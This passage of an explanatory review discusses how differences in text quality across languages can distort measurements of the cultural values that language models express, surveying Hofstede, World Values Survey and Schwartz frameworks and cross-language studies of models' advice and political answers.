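# Text quality and the cultural values that language models express

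## What is measured, and how quality and values can be mixed up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give advice on marriage, work and family that favours some values over others. Researchers study these leanings by putting survey questions or everyday dilemmas to a model and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. The values they infer from the answers are the model's *expressed cultural values*, and how closely these match the values of a particular population is its *cultural alignment*. Neither term implies that the model holds any values. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, likewise refers only to a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it.

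Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, in English, whether she should accept the marriage her parents have arranged. It tells her that the decision is hers and suggests how to refuse. She asks again in Hindi and gets a few sentences about how family and happiness both matter and every situation is different. On a scale from 1 (collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (individualist, putting the person's own choice first), a reader might give the English reply 4.5 and the Hindi reply 3. The lower score may mean that the model is less individualist in Hindi, as anyone who saw only the scores would conclude, or it may only mean that the model writes worse Hindi, since bad writing tends towards generalities.

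A few vague replies can create a difference between languages. If seven in ten Hindi replies score 4.5, like the English ones, and the other three are too vague to score anything but 3, the Hindi average is 4.05. That is 0.45 points below the English average, even though every Hindi reply that takes a position takes the same one as the English replies.

In practice, quality and cultural content do change together. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five open models 20 advice questions with no cultural content in six languages, and had another language model grade the answers out of 5. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi still beat Hindi answers translated into English, so the grader was not simply marking down Hindi. Jain and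 Chopra then translated everything into English and asked a language model which culture each answer belonged to. For most answers, it picked the culture associated with the original language.

Hindi also stands out in research on values themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared models in five languages and found mostly secular, self-expressive answers in all of them except Hindi, where some models switched to more traditional ones. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found few significant differences between the same model's answers in English and in Chinese, one of the languages with better answers in Jain and Chopra's test. The values a model expresses may therefore shift more in languages where its answers are worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies used different models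 and definitions of values.

A vague answer may also be a polite one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how models respond to users who get a fact wrong. Four of the seven models contradicted users outright less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English, which fits the usual description of the cultures around those languages as more indirect. But cultural style doesn't account for everything either, since five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, while earlier research describes praise in South Asia as rather guarded.

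### Three frameworks for values

Most evaluations take their definition of values from research on people. Geert Hofstede compared employees of IBM across countries around 1970 and described national cultures by their positions on a few dimensions. There are now six:

- **Individualism**: how far a society leaves people to look after themselves and their immediate families.
- **Power distance**: how far its less powerful members expect and accept inequality.
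- **Masculinity**: a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success.
- **Uncertainty avoidance**: discomfort with ambiguous situations.
- **Long-term orientation**: an emphasis on thrift and education for the future.
- **Indulgence**: freedom to enjoy life and have fun.

The questionnaire that goes with the theory is the Value Survey Module, or VSM. Its current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 scored questions, four for each dimension, and six more about the respondent's background. For individualism, respondents rate four features of an ideal job from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance): time for personal life (question 1), job security (question 4), interesting work (question 6) and a job that family and friends respect (question 9). If *m* stands for a group's average answer to a question,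 the score is

individualism = 35 × (*m*4 − *m*1) + 35 × (*m*9 − *m*6) + a constant.

A group counts as individualist if it cares more about free time and interesting work than about security and the family's respect. Changing the average answer to one question by one step moves the score by 35 points, so misreading a question can change a model's score a lot. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a score equal to the formula's constant, as would a group that really does value the four things equally.

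The VSM is unreliable even with people. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of its scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries and found that answers to the questions within each scale were barely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that researchers usually want above 0.70, was 0.04 for individualism and negative for power distance. Hofstede himself insisted, in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, that the scores only support comparisons between matched groups, which are alike in everything except nationality. Comparing a model's score with a country's published score is therefore doubtful. Comparing one model's scores in two languages is closer to a matched design, provided that the model understands both versions equally well and the versions are equivalent. Geert Hofstede's download page, *VSM 2013*, posts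 translations sent in by users "without quality control".

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values and beliefs since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the differences between countries on a map with two axes. According to *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

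Shalom Schwartz's theory starts from individuals and distinguishes ten basic values, among them self-direction, achievement, tradition and benevolence. It arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict, so someone who rates self-direction high tends to rate conformity low.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen instruments for measuring values in language models and notes that all three frameworks address personal autonomy, but their scores cannot be converted into one another. Anyone claiming that a model is "more individualist in English" therefore needs to name the scale they used. Only three of the fourteen instruments came with any statistics on reliability, meaning whether measuring again gives the same result.

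### Three ways of getting answers

**Multiple choice** is the most common method. The model reads a question and picks an option, or the researcher looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that used surveys in some form, and 22 of them asked for categorical answers. This method takes little effort, and no one has to interpret the reply. But it assumes that the chosen option reflects the model's values, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models have answering habits, such as a preference for "no" or for the option listed second, which vary with the model and the language. Forced choice can also hide neutrality. As a check on CDEval, a multiple-choice benchmark, its developers let GPT-4 answer a few questions in free text. Didenko and colleagues report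 that five of the six answers favoured neither side.

**Simulated survey respondents** are personas adopted by a language model. The prompt describes a person, such as a 35-year-old woman from Brazil, and the model answers as that person might. With enough personas, researchers can build a synthetic sample to compare with a real one. *Algorithmic fidelity* is how well such a sample reproduces the answers of the group it imitates. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes the record as mixed, with results that depend on the questionnaire, the country and the modelling choices. Answers can be plausible without matching the real group's answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic answers matched some averages of a real survey but differed in their spread and in how the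 variables were related.

Libovický ran a version without personas, treating each sampled conversation as one respondent. A Mistral model came about as close to average American answers as Western countries come to each other, with a mean squared difference of 0.022 on answers scaled from 0 to 1. When the same model always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling, the difference rose to 0.188. Changing this technical setting moved the model's answers further than any national difference in the comparison. The difference between Germans and Iranians in the same data, for example, is 0.069.

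**Open-ended text** is closest to ordinary use. The model writes a free answer, and a *value judge* (a person, a classifier or another language model) scores the values in it. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas, including arranged marriage, to three commercial models on behalf of users from ten countries. Two language models then rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same countries would predict. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.575, so they broadly agreed but must often have rated the same reply differently.

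Jeripity Venkata also compared prompts in the user's own language with English prompts that named the same country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's language, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. Vagueness could easily produce a shift like Claude's. If a clear reply scores 4 and a vague one 3, one extra vague reply in seven moves the average by 0.14. Gemini's shift is harder to explain by vagueness, unless its English replies were on the collectivist side of the midpoint.

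The methods are not interchangeable. Didenko and colleagues cite another benchmark, STONIC, in which the median rank correlation between the same model's questionnaire values and free-text values was 0.04, which is practically none. Text quality also affects the methods' scores in different ways. A multiple-choice score depends on how well the model reads the question and keeps to the format, while a free-text score also depends on how well the model writes and how the judge reacts to bad writing.

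### Capability, text quality and fluency

*Capability* is a model's general ability as measured by benchmarks. *Text quality* is how well a particular text is written and does its task, apart from the values it supports. *Fluency* is the part of text quality that covers how grammatical, natural and readable the language is. Researchers often use capability as a stand-in for text quality because benchmark scores are easy to look up, but a model with excellent scores in English can still write poor Igbo.

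A text can also be fluent and off the point. For example, an eldest son might ask whether he may take a job abroad while his parents grow old, and the reply might explain, in faultless Korean, how to apply for a work visa. The reply would pass a fluency check, but a judge who has to score its values might well mistake its failure to mention the parents for individualism.

Human raters can tell the quality of an answer's language apart from its cultural content. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate the two separately. For most of the eight models, the cultural content was already poor in English and was not significantly worse in Igbo. The main declines were in the quality of the language and its fit to the situation.

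Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, asked native Arabic speakers to rate the cultural appropriateness of replies and to write down their reasons. Gemini 3.1 and the Arabic-centred model Fanar 2.0 scored almost the same, at 3.84 and 3.83 out of 5, but the reasons for their low ratings differed. For Gemini, 28% of the reasons concerned a secular or Western framing and only 6% factual or scriptural errors; for Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%. A single score would have hidden that raters objected more often to values in Gemini's replies and to accuracy in Fanar's. Another 18% of the complaints about Gemini concerned excessive neutrality. These raters saw declining to take sides on something their community regards as settled as a stance in itself, so it would be a mistake to treat every noncommittal answer as poor quality.

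### Four ways quality and values can be related

| Relation | Example | What a reported difference between languages would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Quality distorts the measurement | The model advises refusal in both languages, but its Hindi is so garbled that the judge settles on 3 | At least part of it is an error, and better measurement would shrink it |
| A shared cause affects both | The little training text in a small language is mostly religious, so the model writes stiffly and gives pious advice | It is real, and better prose alone would not remove it |
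| Language affects values through quality | The model cannot phrase a tactful refusal in Hebrew, so it advises going along with the parents | It is real, and better prose would reduce it |
| The two are unrelated | The model writes equally good French and English and still gives different advice | It is real, and quality has no part in it |

More than one of these can hold at once.

Similar distortion occurs in surveys of people. In pilot work in Sri Lanka for *LKValues* (2026), many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important, apparently because they were unfamiliar with the term. They endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. A model that only partly understands a question could give the same false impression. Researchers can also introduce distortion themselves. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), for example,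 counted unrecognisable replies as the neutral option 3.

The shared-cause explanation rests on two links, from scarce text to weak language and from scarce text to different values. There is good evidence for the link to weak language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave roughly 80 models two sets of factual questions, one about local culture and one with no cultural content, each in English and in one of 13 local languages. On the culture-free questions English won almost everywhere, and its lead was largest where a language has few resources: 1.22 points on their ability scale for Telugu and Nepali, against 0.54 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. They then subtracted this gap from the gap on the cultural questions:

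knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on culture-free questions).

The result favoured the local language in 98% of cases, including many where the raw scores had favoured English. So weak command of a language can hide what a model can draw on in that language, and can even reverse a comparison between languages. The subtraction works because every question has a right answer. Since value questions have none, the method does not apply to them directly, and linking scarce text to different values requires other evidence.

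If language affects values through quality, quality is a *mediator*, a factor through which one thing affects another. The scarce text in the shared-cause example is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both things being compared. It is hard to tell a mediator from a confounder using only a correlation, and the influence might even run the other way, from values to quality. Jain and Chopra interpret their own results this way, saying that the change of cultural context affected the quality of the answer. They measured both in the same answers and didn't vary either separately, so their data fit several of these explanations.

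Poor writing cannot be the explanation in one case. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) gave the VSM to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and never generates text. Switching the persona from American to Saudi moved the model's answers in the direction of the difference between the two countries in Hofstede's scores. In English, the shift in that direction was 87% of the human difference, and in Arabic it was 62%. Comprehension could still be an explanation, because the smaller shift in Arabic was associated mainly with the language of the questions, and the model was less confident in Arabic.

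### What users meet, and what equal quality would show

How an evaluator should treat quality depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone deciding whether to offer a chatbot to Hindi speakers needs to know what values those users will meet in its replies. The woman who asked about her marriage got generalities, whatever the reason. For this purpose, the evaluator should not correct the replies for quality but should describe them carefully. A reply with no usable advice is different from moderate advice, and averaging it in as a 3 hides the difference. In the example at the start, readers learn more from "seven replies in ten are individualist and three give no usable advice" than from an average of 4.05.

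To find out whether training gave the model different values in Hindi, or whether the difference would survive in a model with better Hindi, an evaluator needs to know what values the model would express if its text were equally good in both languages. The existing texts can't show this, so the evaluator has to produce new ones by experiment or estimate the result, such as by regression adjustment. In the Hindi example, the estimate would be 4.5 in both languages, but this assumes that the three vague replies would have resembled the other seven had they been clearer. That assumption could be wrong, because the model might be vague precisely where its Hindi advice would have been more collectivist.

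If language affects values through text quality, adjusting for quality removes part of the difference that users experience. This is appropriate for comparing values at equal quality, but misleading for describing what users encounter. If scarce training text is a shared cause of differences in quality and values, quality is partly a proxy for that scarcity. Adjusting for it can then remove some of a real difference in values that would remain even if the prose improved.

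Having a model write in English as a native speaker of another language avoids differences in text quality between languages, but it also changes the advice the model gives. Won and Hu (2026) tested this in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, using 600 questions about personal relationships, 13 languages and eight models. One question concerned a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply, translated into English, softened the complaint and presented it as a way to improve the relationship. Its English reply as a "native Korean speaker" demanded that he take responsibility. When asked to choose a course of action, the model chose redirection in Korean and confrontation as the persona. Across the whole study, the personas leaned further towards confrontation than the native-language replies did.

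Asking for better writing can have a similar side effect. When Altinisik and colleagues told models to answer clearly and objectively, the ratings of the general-purpose models hardly changed, but the rating of Allam-7B, an Arabic-centred model, fell by 0.68 points on the five-point scale.

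## What comparisons between models and languages have found

Zhong and colleagues suggested that models may express different values because some generate better text than others. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea, mostly by checking whether more capable models match human populations better or answer more consistently across languages.

### Six models in English and Chinese

Zhong and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six chat models from 2023, which were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training), two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen (14 and 72 billion) and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. Each prompt described a person using one of nine nationalities, two genders and three ages, which made 54 simulated identities. Each model answered the 24 questions ten times as each identity, and the researchers averaged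 the ten answers. This produced 12,960 replies per model in each of three conditions: English, English with the answer options shuffled, and Chinese.

The simulated nationality had little effect. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and condition, the spread between simulated nationalities was less than half the spread between the real countries.

To compare conditions, the researchers devised a measure called SS_h, the silhouette score with human reference. The six Hofstede scores of a simulated nationality place it at a point in a six-dimensional space, and SS_h measures how far these points move when the condition changes:

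SS_h = (1 / 2*N*) × the sum of (*b* − *a*) / *a*_h

*a* is a nationality's average distance from the other nationalities in the same condition, and *b* is its average distance from the nationalities in the other condition. *a*_h is the real country's average distance from the other countries in Hofstede's data. The sum runs over all *N* nationalities in both conditions, so it has 2*N* terms. If simulated nationalities lie 10 points apart within each language and 40 points apart between languages, while real countries lie 50 points apart, SS_h is (40 − 10) / 50 = 0.6. A value above 1 means that switching the condition moves the model further than the typical distance between real countries.

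| Model | SS_h, options shuffled | SS_h, English to Chinese | Individualism: English / shuffled / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.430 | 1.357 | 20 / 8 / 94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.228 | 0.581 | 45 / 29 / 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.574 | 0.707 | 67 / 28 / 30 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.033 | 0.622 | 83 / 7 / 72 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.483 | 0.961 | 74 / 47 / 11 |
| Mixtral | 0.680 | 0.660 | 70 / 30 / 48 |

SS_h ranged from 0.228 to 1.033 for shuffling and from 0.581 to 1.357 for language, and its average was 43% higher for language. Zhong and colleagues concluded that language was the most important influence on the values a model expresses.

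Much of that 43% comes from two models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They gave too many unrecognisable replies in Chinese (about 7% and 24%), so the researchers had them answer the Chinese questions in English. These two models had the highest and lowest figures for language. The other four averaged nearly the same for language (0.74) as for shuffling (0.69). The answers of two of them, Qwen 14B and Mixtral, changed more when the order of the options changed than when the language did.

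The raw answers are stronger evidence that language has an effect. For every model, the average answers to the 24 questions correlated less between English and Chinese than between the two English versions (0.32 versus 0.89 for Llama 2 7B).

Someone could easily mistake the effect of a disturbance on the individualism scores for a cultural difference. Five of the six models scored lower in Chinese than in English, as one might expect from Hofstede's individualism ratings of 20 for China and 91 for the United States. But shuffling the English options also lowered the scores of all six models. Qwen 14B fell from 83 to 7, a larger drop than the 71-point gap between the two countries.

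### Does ability explain the differences between models?

Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on the same data, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen, but models from the same family still expressed different values. Since larger models understand questions better and write better, Zhong and colleagues inferred that the differences within a family come from how well the models generate text rather than from training data. In English, the values of the 13B and 70B Llama models were closest to those of the Qwen models of similar size.

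They then compared the differences in values with differences in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Pairs of models with a large gap in values often had a large gap in scores too. But some pairs with similar scores had different values, which weakens the evidence that ability explains the differences in values.

The evidence is limited in other ways. Six models form only 15 pairs, and each model appears in five of them, so a single unusual model can produce five large gaps. Zhong and colleagues used MMLU, a test of knowledge, as their measure of text generation. They didn't rate any text, although the models' replies included a short reason for each choice that they could have graded. The MMLU scores are also for performance in English, so they don't measure how well a model handles Chinese.

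Training models of different sizes on the same data does not rule out data as a cause of differences in the values they express. A larger model can retain more of that data, including views that appear rarely, and it may respond differently to the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Size affects both of these as well as the quality of the prose.

Zhong and colleagues call the link between values and ability a hypothesis and leave a test that measures text quality and values together to future work. They are less careful in their limitations section, where they refer to a finding that "variations in text quality result in different cultural values".

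Their table allows a rough check of whether weak Chinese caused the differences between languages. If it did, the larger models in a family should show smaller differences. SS_h falls from 1.357 for Llama 2 7B to 0.581 for the 13B model, but rises to 0.707 for the 70B model. In the Qwen family, it rises with model size, from 0.622 to 0.961.

### Capability and the match with a population

Measuring which values a model expresses is different from measuring how well they match a population's values. Suppose a model scores 4.5 for individualism in English and 3 in Hindi. Zhong's method would register a large difference between the languages. But if Hindi speakers themselves average 3, the model is well aligned in Hindi, even if it scored 3 because its answers were vague.

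In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and to summarise what each citizen said. No prompt named a country, so the language was the only clue to who the citizens were. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither.

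The researchers scored each topic by the share of citizens in favour and compared these scores with the shares in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A model does well on this measure if it orders the topics correctly by popularity, even if it gets the percentages wrong.

They analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression, a method suited to repeated measurements of the same few models. In words, the equation is:

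alignment = model's baseline + *β*₁ × self-consistency + slope × capability + error

- **The model's baseline** is a separate starting level for each of the six models. The method treats these levels as draws from a common bell curve, so that many measurements of one model don't count as many independent models.
- **Self-consistency** is the correlation between a model's scores when the researchers ask about the same topics again.
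- **Capability** is the model's average score on three or four benchmarks in the language concerned. It has a separate slope for each family in each language, eight in all, so capability may help Gemma in Danish and do nothing for OpenAI's models in Dutch.
- **The error** is whatever remains unexplained.

More capable Gemma models were better aligned in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the slope of alignment against capability was 0.11 in English, just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). It was indistinguishable from zero in Danish (0.009) and Portuguese (0.089), and negative in Dutch (−0.19, *p* = 0.004).

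The Dutch result, in which better models appear to do worse, is based on only three models. Their published Dutch benchmark scores average about 60 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 72 for GPT-4 Turbo and 71 for GPT-4o, so the slope compares one weaker model with two stronger ones that score about the same.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that capability may improve alignment up to a threshold, because a more capable model knows more about the culture and follows instructions better. Beyond that threshold, other factors would matter more. The Danish scores fit this idea. Gemma's averages run from about 30 to 66, the range where greater capability should help, and OpenAI's run from 67 to 74, where it should not. However, the threshold then coincides with a change of company and training methods. The authors propose testing the idea on a single family with a wider range of sizes, such as Qwen 2.5.

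The coefficient for self-consistency was 0.62, so at equal capability, a model whose self-consistency was 0.1 higher had an alignment score about 0.06 higher. That is a fair amount, since the best alignment scores were only around 0.4. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with any survey. In Portuguese, GPT-4o had the best benchmark scores of the OpenAI models, but its alignment fell back to about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its self-consistency followed roughly the same pattern.

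Capability may improve alignment partly by making models more self-consistent. If so, self-consistency is a mediator, and including it in the regression hides part of capability's effect. The small slopes for OpenAI's models therefore do not prove that capability had no effect on their alignment.

The study is also less informative about very bad text. The researchers discarded replies in the wrong language or format, leaving between 111 and 299 of the 300 for each model and language. They had already dropped the Llama and Mistral models after early trials because these either failed to follow the instructions consistently or always answered in English. If poor text distorts values most in the weakest models, much of the distortion would have been in the material they removed.

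### Online text and cultural knowledge

In an earlier paper, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) linked alignment to the amount of online text in a language. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in 21 combinations of country and language, and told each model to answer as a citizen of the country. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the real national average by at least half of that average. They then compared each language's error rate with the logarithm of its share of the world's websites.

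This share accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. The error rate differed more than fivefold between the languages with the most and the fewest websites. These figures suggest that scarce text harms alignment, and that the newer model, GPT-4o, depended less on the amount of text available.

However, the way of counting errors may exaggerate the relationship. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error if the real average is 2, but an answer of 5 is acceptable if the real average is 8. Questions about whether something is justifiable run from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so a model has less room for error when a population strongly condemns the behavior in question. Ethical norms were one of three topics on which models did noticeably worse in low-resource languages than in others.

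If a language has few websites, a model's training data probably also contains little text in any language about the country where that language is spoken. Hindi and Swahili did better than their share of websites would predict, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect this is because English is widely used in India and Kenya. If so, the models answered better because they had learned about these countries from English text, which has little to do with the quality of their Hindi or Swahili.

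Kazemi and colleagues also found that errors on American values in English increased from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues found that alignment with those values in English improved between the same two models. The studies differ in their questions, prompts and scoring, and the effect of a better model evidently depends on these choices.

In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models' cultural knowledge directly. They wrote 44,100 questions with reference answers about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, half in English and half in the local language. All the models did worse on Spanish-speaking cultures when the questions were in Spanish. GPT-4o, for example, scored 87.5% in English and 76.1% in Spanish. On Chinese culture, many models did better in Chinese, including Qwen 2.5 14B, which rose from 78.3% to 87.1%.

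Almost every model answered questions about family life in Spanish-speaking cultures well in English and badly in Spanish, but answered questions about religion well in Spanish and badly in English. Weak Spanish could explain the general drop in accuracy, but it should have lowered accuracy on both topics. Models seem to have learned different things about a culture from texts in different languages, which could affect their advice about family or religion even when they write well.

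Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher on Spanish-speaking cultures in Spanish when it reasoned at length before answering (73.4%, compared with 71.3% without reasoning). The gain was somewhat larger on Chinese culture in Chinese (89.3%, compared with 83.8%). The authors think the gains were limited because reasoning can't replace knowledge that a model never acquired.

Their best-known slogan, "Language≠Culture", has weaker support. It rests on the results of PolyLM, a family of models with extra multilingual training, which did much worse than Qwen models of similar size. But even in English, PolyLM 13B answered only 45.8% of the questions about Spanish-speaking cultures correctly, compared with 87.0% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Since PolyLM is a much weaker model even in English, we can't tell from this comparison whether multilingual training helps with culture.

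### Do better models differ less between languages?

If poor text alone caused the differences between languages, the differences should shrink as models improve. The largest tests of this use political opinions, which overlap with cultural values on some subjects, such as religion, family and authority.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and it scores the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10. The researchers used 11 wordings of the prompt in each language and tested every pair of languages for a significant difference.

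| Family, from smallest to largest model | Pairs that differ on the social axis (of 91) | Pairs that differ on the economic axis (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 16, 49, 43 | 13, 31, 33 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 19, 31 | 2, 25 |
| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 28, 53 | 36, 44 |

In each family, the largest model had more significant differences than the smallest, which is the opposite of what the quality explanation predicts. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop finer ideological distinctions between languages.

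Yet they also report that the languages mostly moved closer together in larger models. Aya Expanse 8B was spread over several quadrants of the compass, while nearly all the languages of the 32B version were clustered closely on the libertarian left. The test measures whether the 11 scores in one language tend to be higher than the 11 in another, and its result depends little on how far apart they are. Steadier answers can therefore produce more significant pairs even when the differences are smaller. Suppose Turkish and English differ by 2 points in a small model, but rewording the prompt moves the scores by 3 points either way. The two sets overlap, and the test may find no significant difference. If the languages differ by 1 point in a larger model and rewording moves the scores by only 0.3, the sets don't overlap and the difference is significant.

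Even so, poor replies can't explain all of these results. The Qwen models almost never gave an unusable answer in any language, yet the larger versions' answers still differed significantly between dozens of language pairs. Aya officially supports Turkish, and Aya Expanse 8B rarely failed to answer in it. But its Turkish answers were firmly on the authoritarian right, whereas one would expect answers to misunderstood questions to be closer to the centre. However, poor comprehension could well explain Llama's Slovenian results, because Llama doesn't officially support the language and the 70B model's Slovenian answers were among its most centrist.

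Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, gave the same test to 15 models in up to 33 languages. To exclude languages that a model didn't know, they had it translate a text from English and back, then compared the result with the original. Changing the language moved models by an average of 3.15 points from their central position, while assigning a nationality in English moved them by only 1.24. Smaller models often moved less than the largest in their family. When the language changed, Gemma 2 2B moved by 2.95 points and the 27B version by 3.63. Helwe and colleagues describe the smaller models as having a more stable ideology.

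That stability may only mean that small models had no clear position to lose. With English prompts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was on average 5.2 points from the centre of the compass, but its average position across the other prompt languages was only 0.3 points from the centre. For the 72B version, the distances were 4.8 and 2.5. Gemma showed the same pattern, with distances of 3.0 and 0.5 for the smallest model and 6.7 and 3.9 for the largest. Outside English, the small models lost nearly all of their distance from the centre, while the large ones kept about half or more. This would be expected if small models understood the translated statements badly and their errors cancelled out, but it could also happen if different languages shifted their answers in opposite directions.

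Some of the differences in answers between languages were suspect. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, and Helwe and colleagues think the translation may have caused this.

Even if text quality is the whole cause, better models will therefore not necessarily differ less between languages. A model that is bad at every language may give similarly muddled answers in all of them, which makes it look consistent. As it improves, it may start taking clear positions in English and a few other languages while its answers in the rest stay muddled, so the differences grow. They should disappear only when it is good at all of them. Most of the models tested in 2025 were probably between these two stages, so results from the best models are a stronger test of whether text quality is the cause.

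*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tests models on questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with only tens of thousands of speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German. In Romansh, it refused to answer 42% of them and answered yes to 82% of the rest, or about 48% of all the questions.

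A model can answer yes-or-no questions consistently just by favoring one answer. Grok's answers matched on 83.3% of the votes, but it voted no on more than 80% of the questions in every language, so many of its answers would have matched anyway. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time, so favoring one answer can't explain its consistency. Its results are what the quality explanation predicts for a model that handles all four languages well.

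These results may also reflect the choice of languages, which all belong to one country. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that the political opinions expressed by older, weaker models hardly differed between English and four other Western languages. Close agreement between Western languages therefore doesn't require a very good model.

Other tests from 2026 still find differences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages and found that the prompt language often moved answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass. Answers from a persona with libertarian-left views still usually stayed nearer to that corner than to the opposite one. The paper's explanation is that models use much the same political map in every language, but translation and each language's statistics slightly shift where answers fall on it.

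Even small shifts between languages can change how models rank against each other. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the order on an axis reversed when the language changed from English. A finding in English that one model was to the left of another therefore had little better than an even chance of holding in Spanish or French. English, Spanish and French are among the best-supported languages, so bad prose is not an obvious explanation.

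For some subjects, the content of the training texts is the more likely cause. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes reversed their stance on a political issue when the language changed. It notes that when countries with different languages are in a dispute, the texts in each language often reflect that side's account. Even a model that had learned both languages perfectly would still have been trained on two different accounts of the dispute.

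High agreement on political votes may not carry over to personal advice. In Won and Hu's boyfriend example, GPT-5.5 gave different advice in Korean and in English, though it is a later model than the one that was consistent on the Swiss votes.

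## Measuring text quality separately from values

Most of the comparisons so far used model size or benchmark scores in place of text quality. To find out whether GPT-5.5 gives different advice in Korean because its Korean is weaker, researchers have to score the quality of its Korean independently of the advice. They have six main ways of measuring quality.

| Measure | What it picks up | What it misses |
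|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | How well a model understands and solves tasks | The quality of any particular reply |
| Perplexity | How predictable a text is | Whether the text is any good, since vague text is predictable too |
| Counts of grammar errors | Wrong spellings, endings and word forms | Awkward phrasing, and replies that miss the point |
| Rates of repetition and gibberish | Text that has broken down | Any difference between readable texts |
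| Fluency ratings by a language model | Grammar, phrasing and flow together | Faults in languages the rating model knows poorly |
| Ratings by native speakers | Whether a text sounds right to its readers | Patterns that only show up over many texts |

A benchmark gives a model one score per language, so if three in ten Hindi replies are vague, the score doesn't show which three. The scores are also hard to compare between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, accepts well-translated maths questions for such comparisons, but not exams written separately for each country, because nobody has matched their difficulty. MultiBLiMP, a grammar test of whether models prefer correct verb agreement, has 7 items for Gujarati and 4,615 for Old Russian, and verb agreement can't be tested in Chinese, where verbs don't change with the subject.

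### Perplexity and its limits across languages

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of ln *p*ᵢ)

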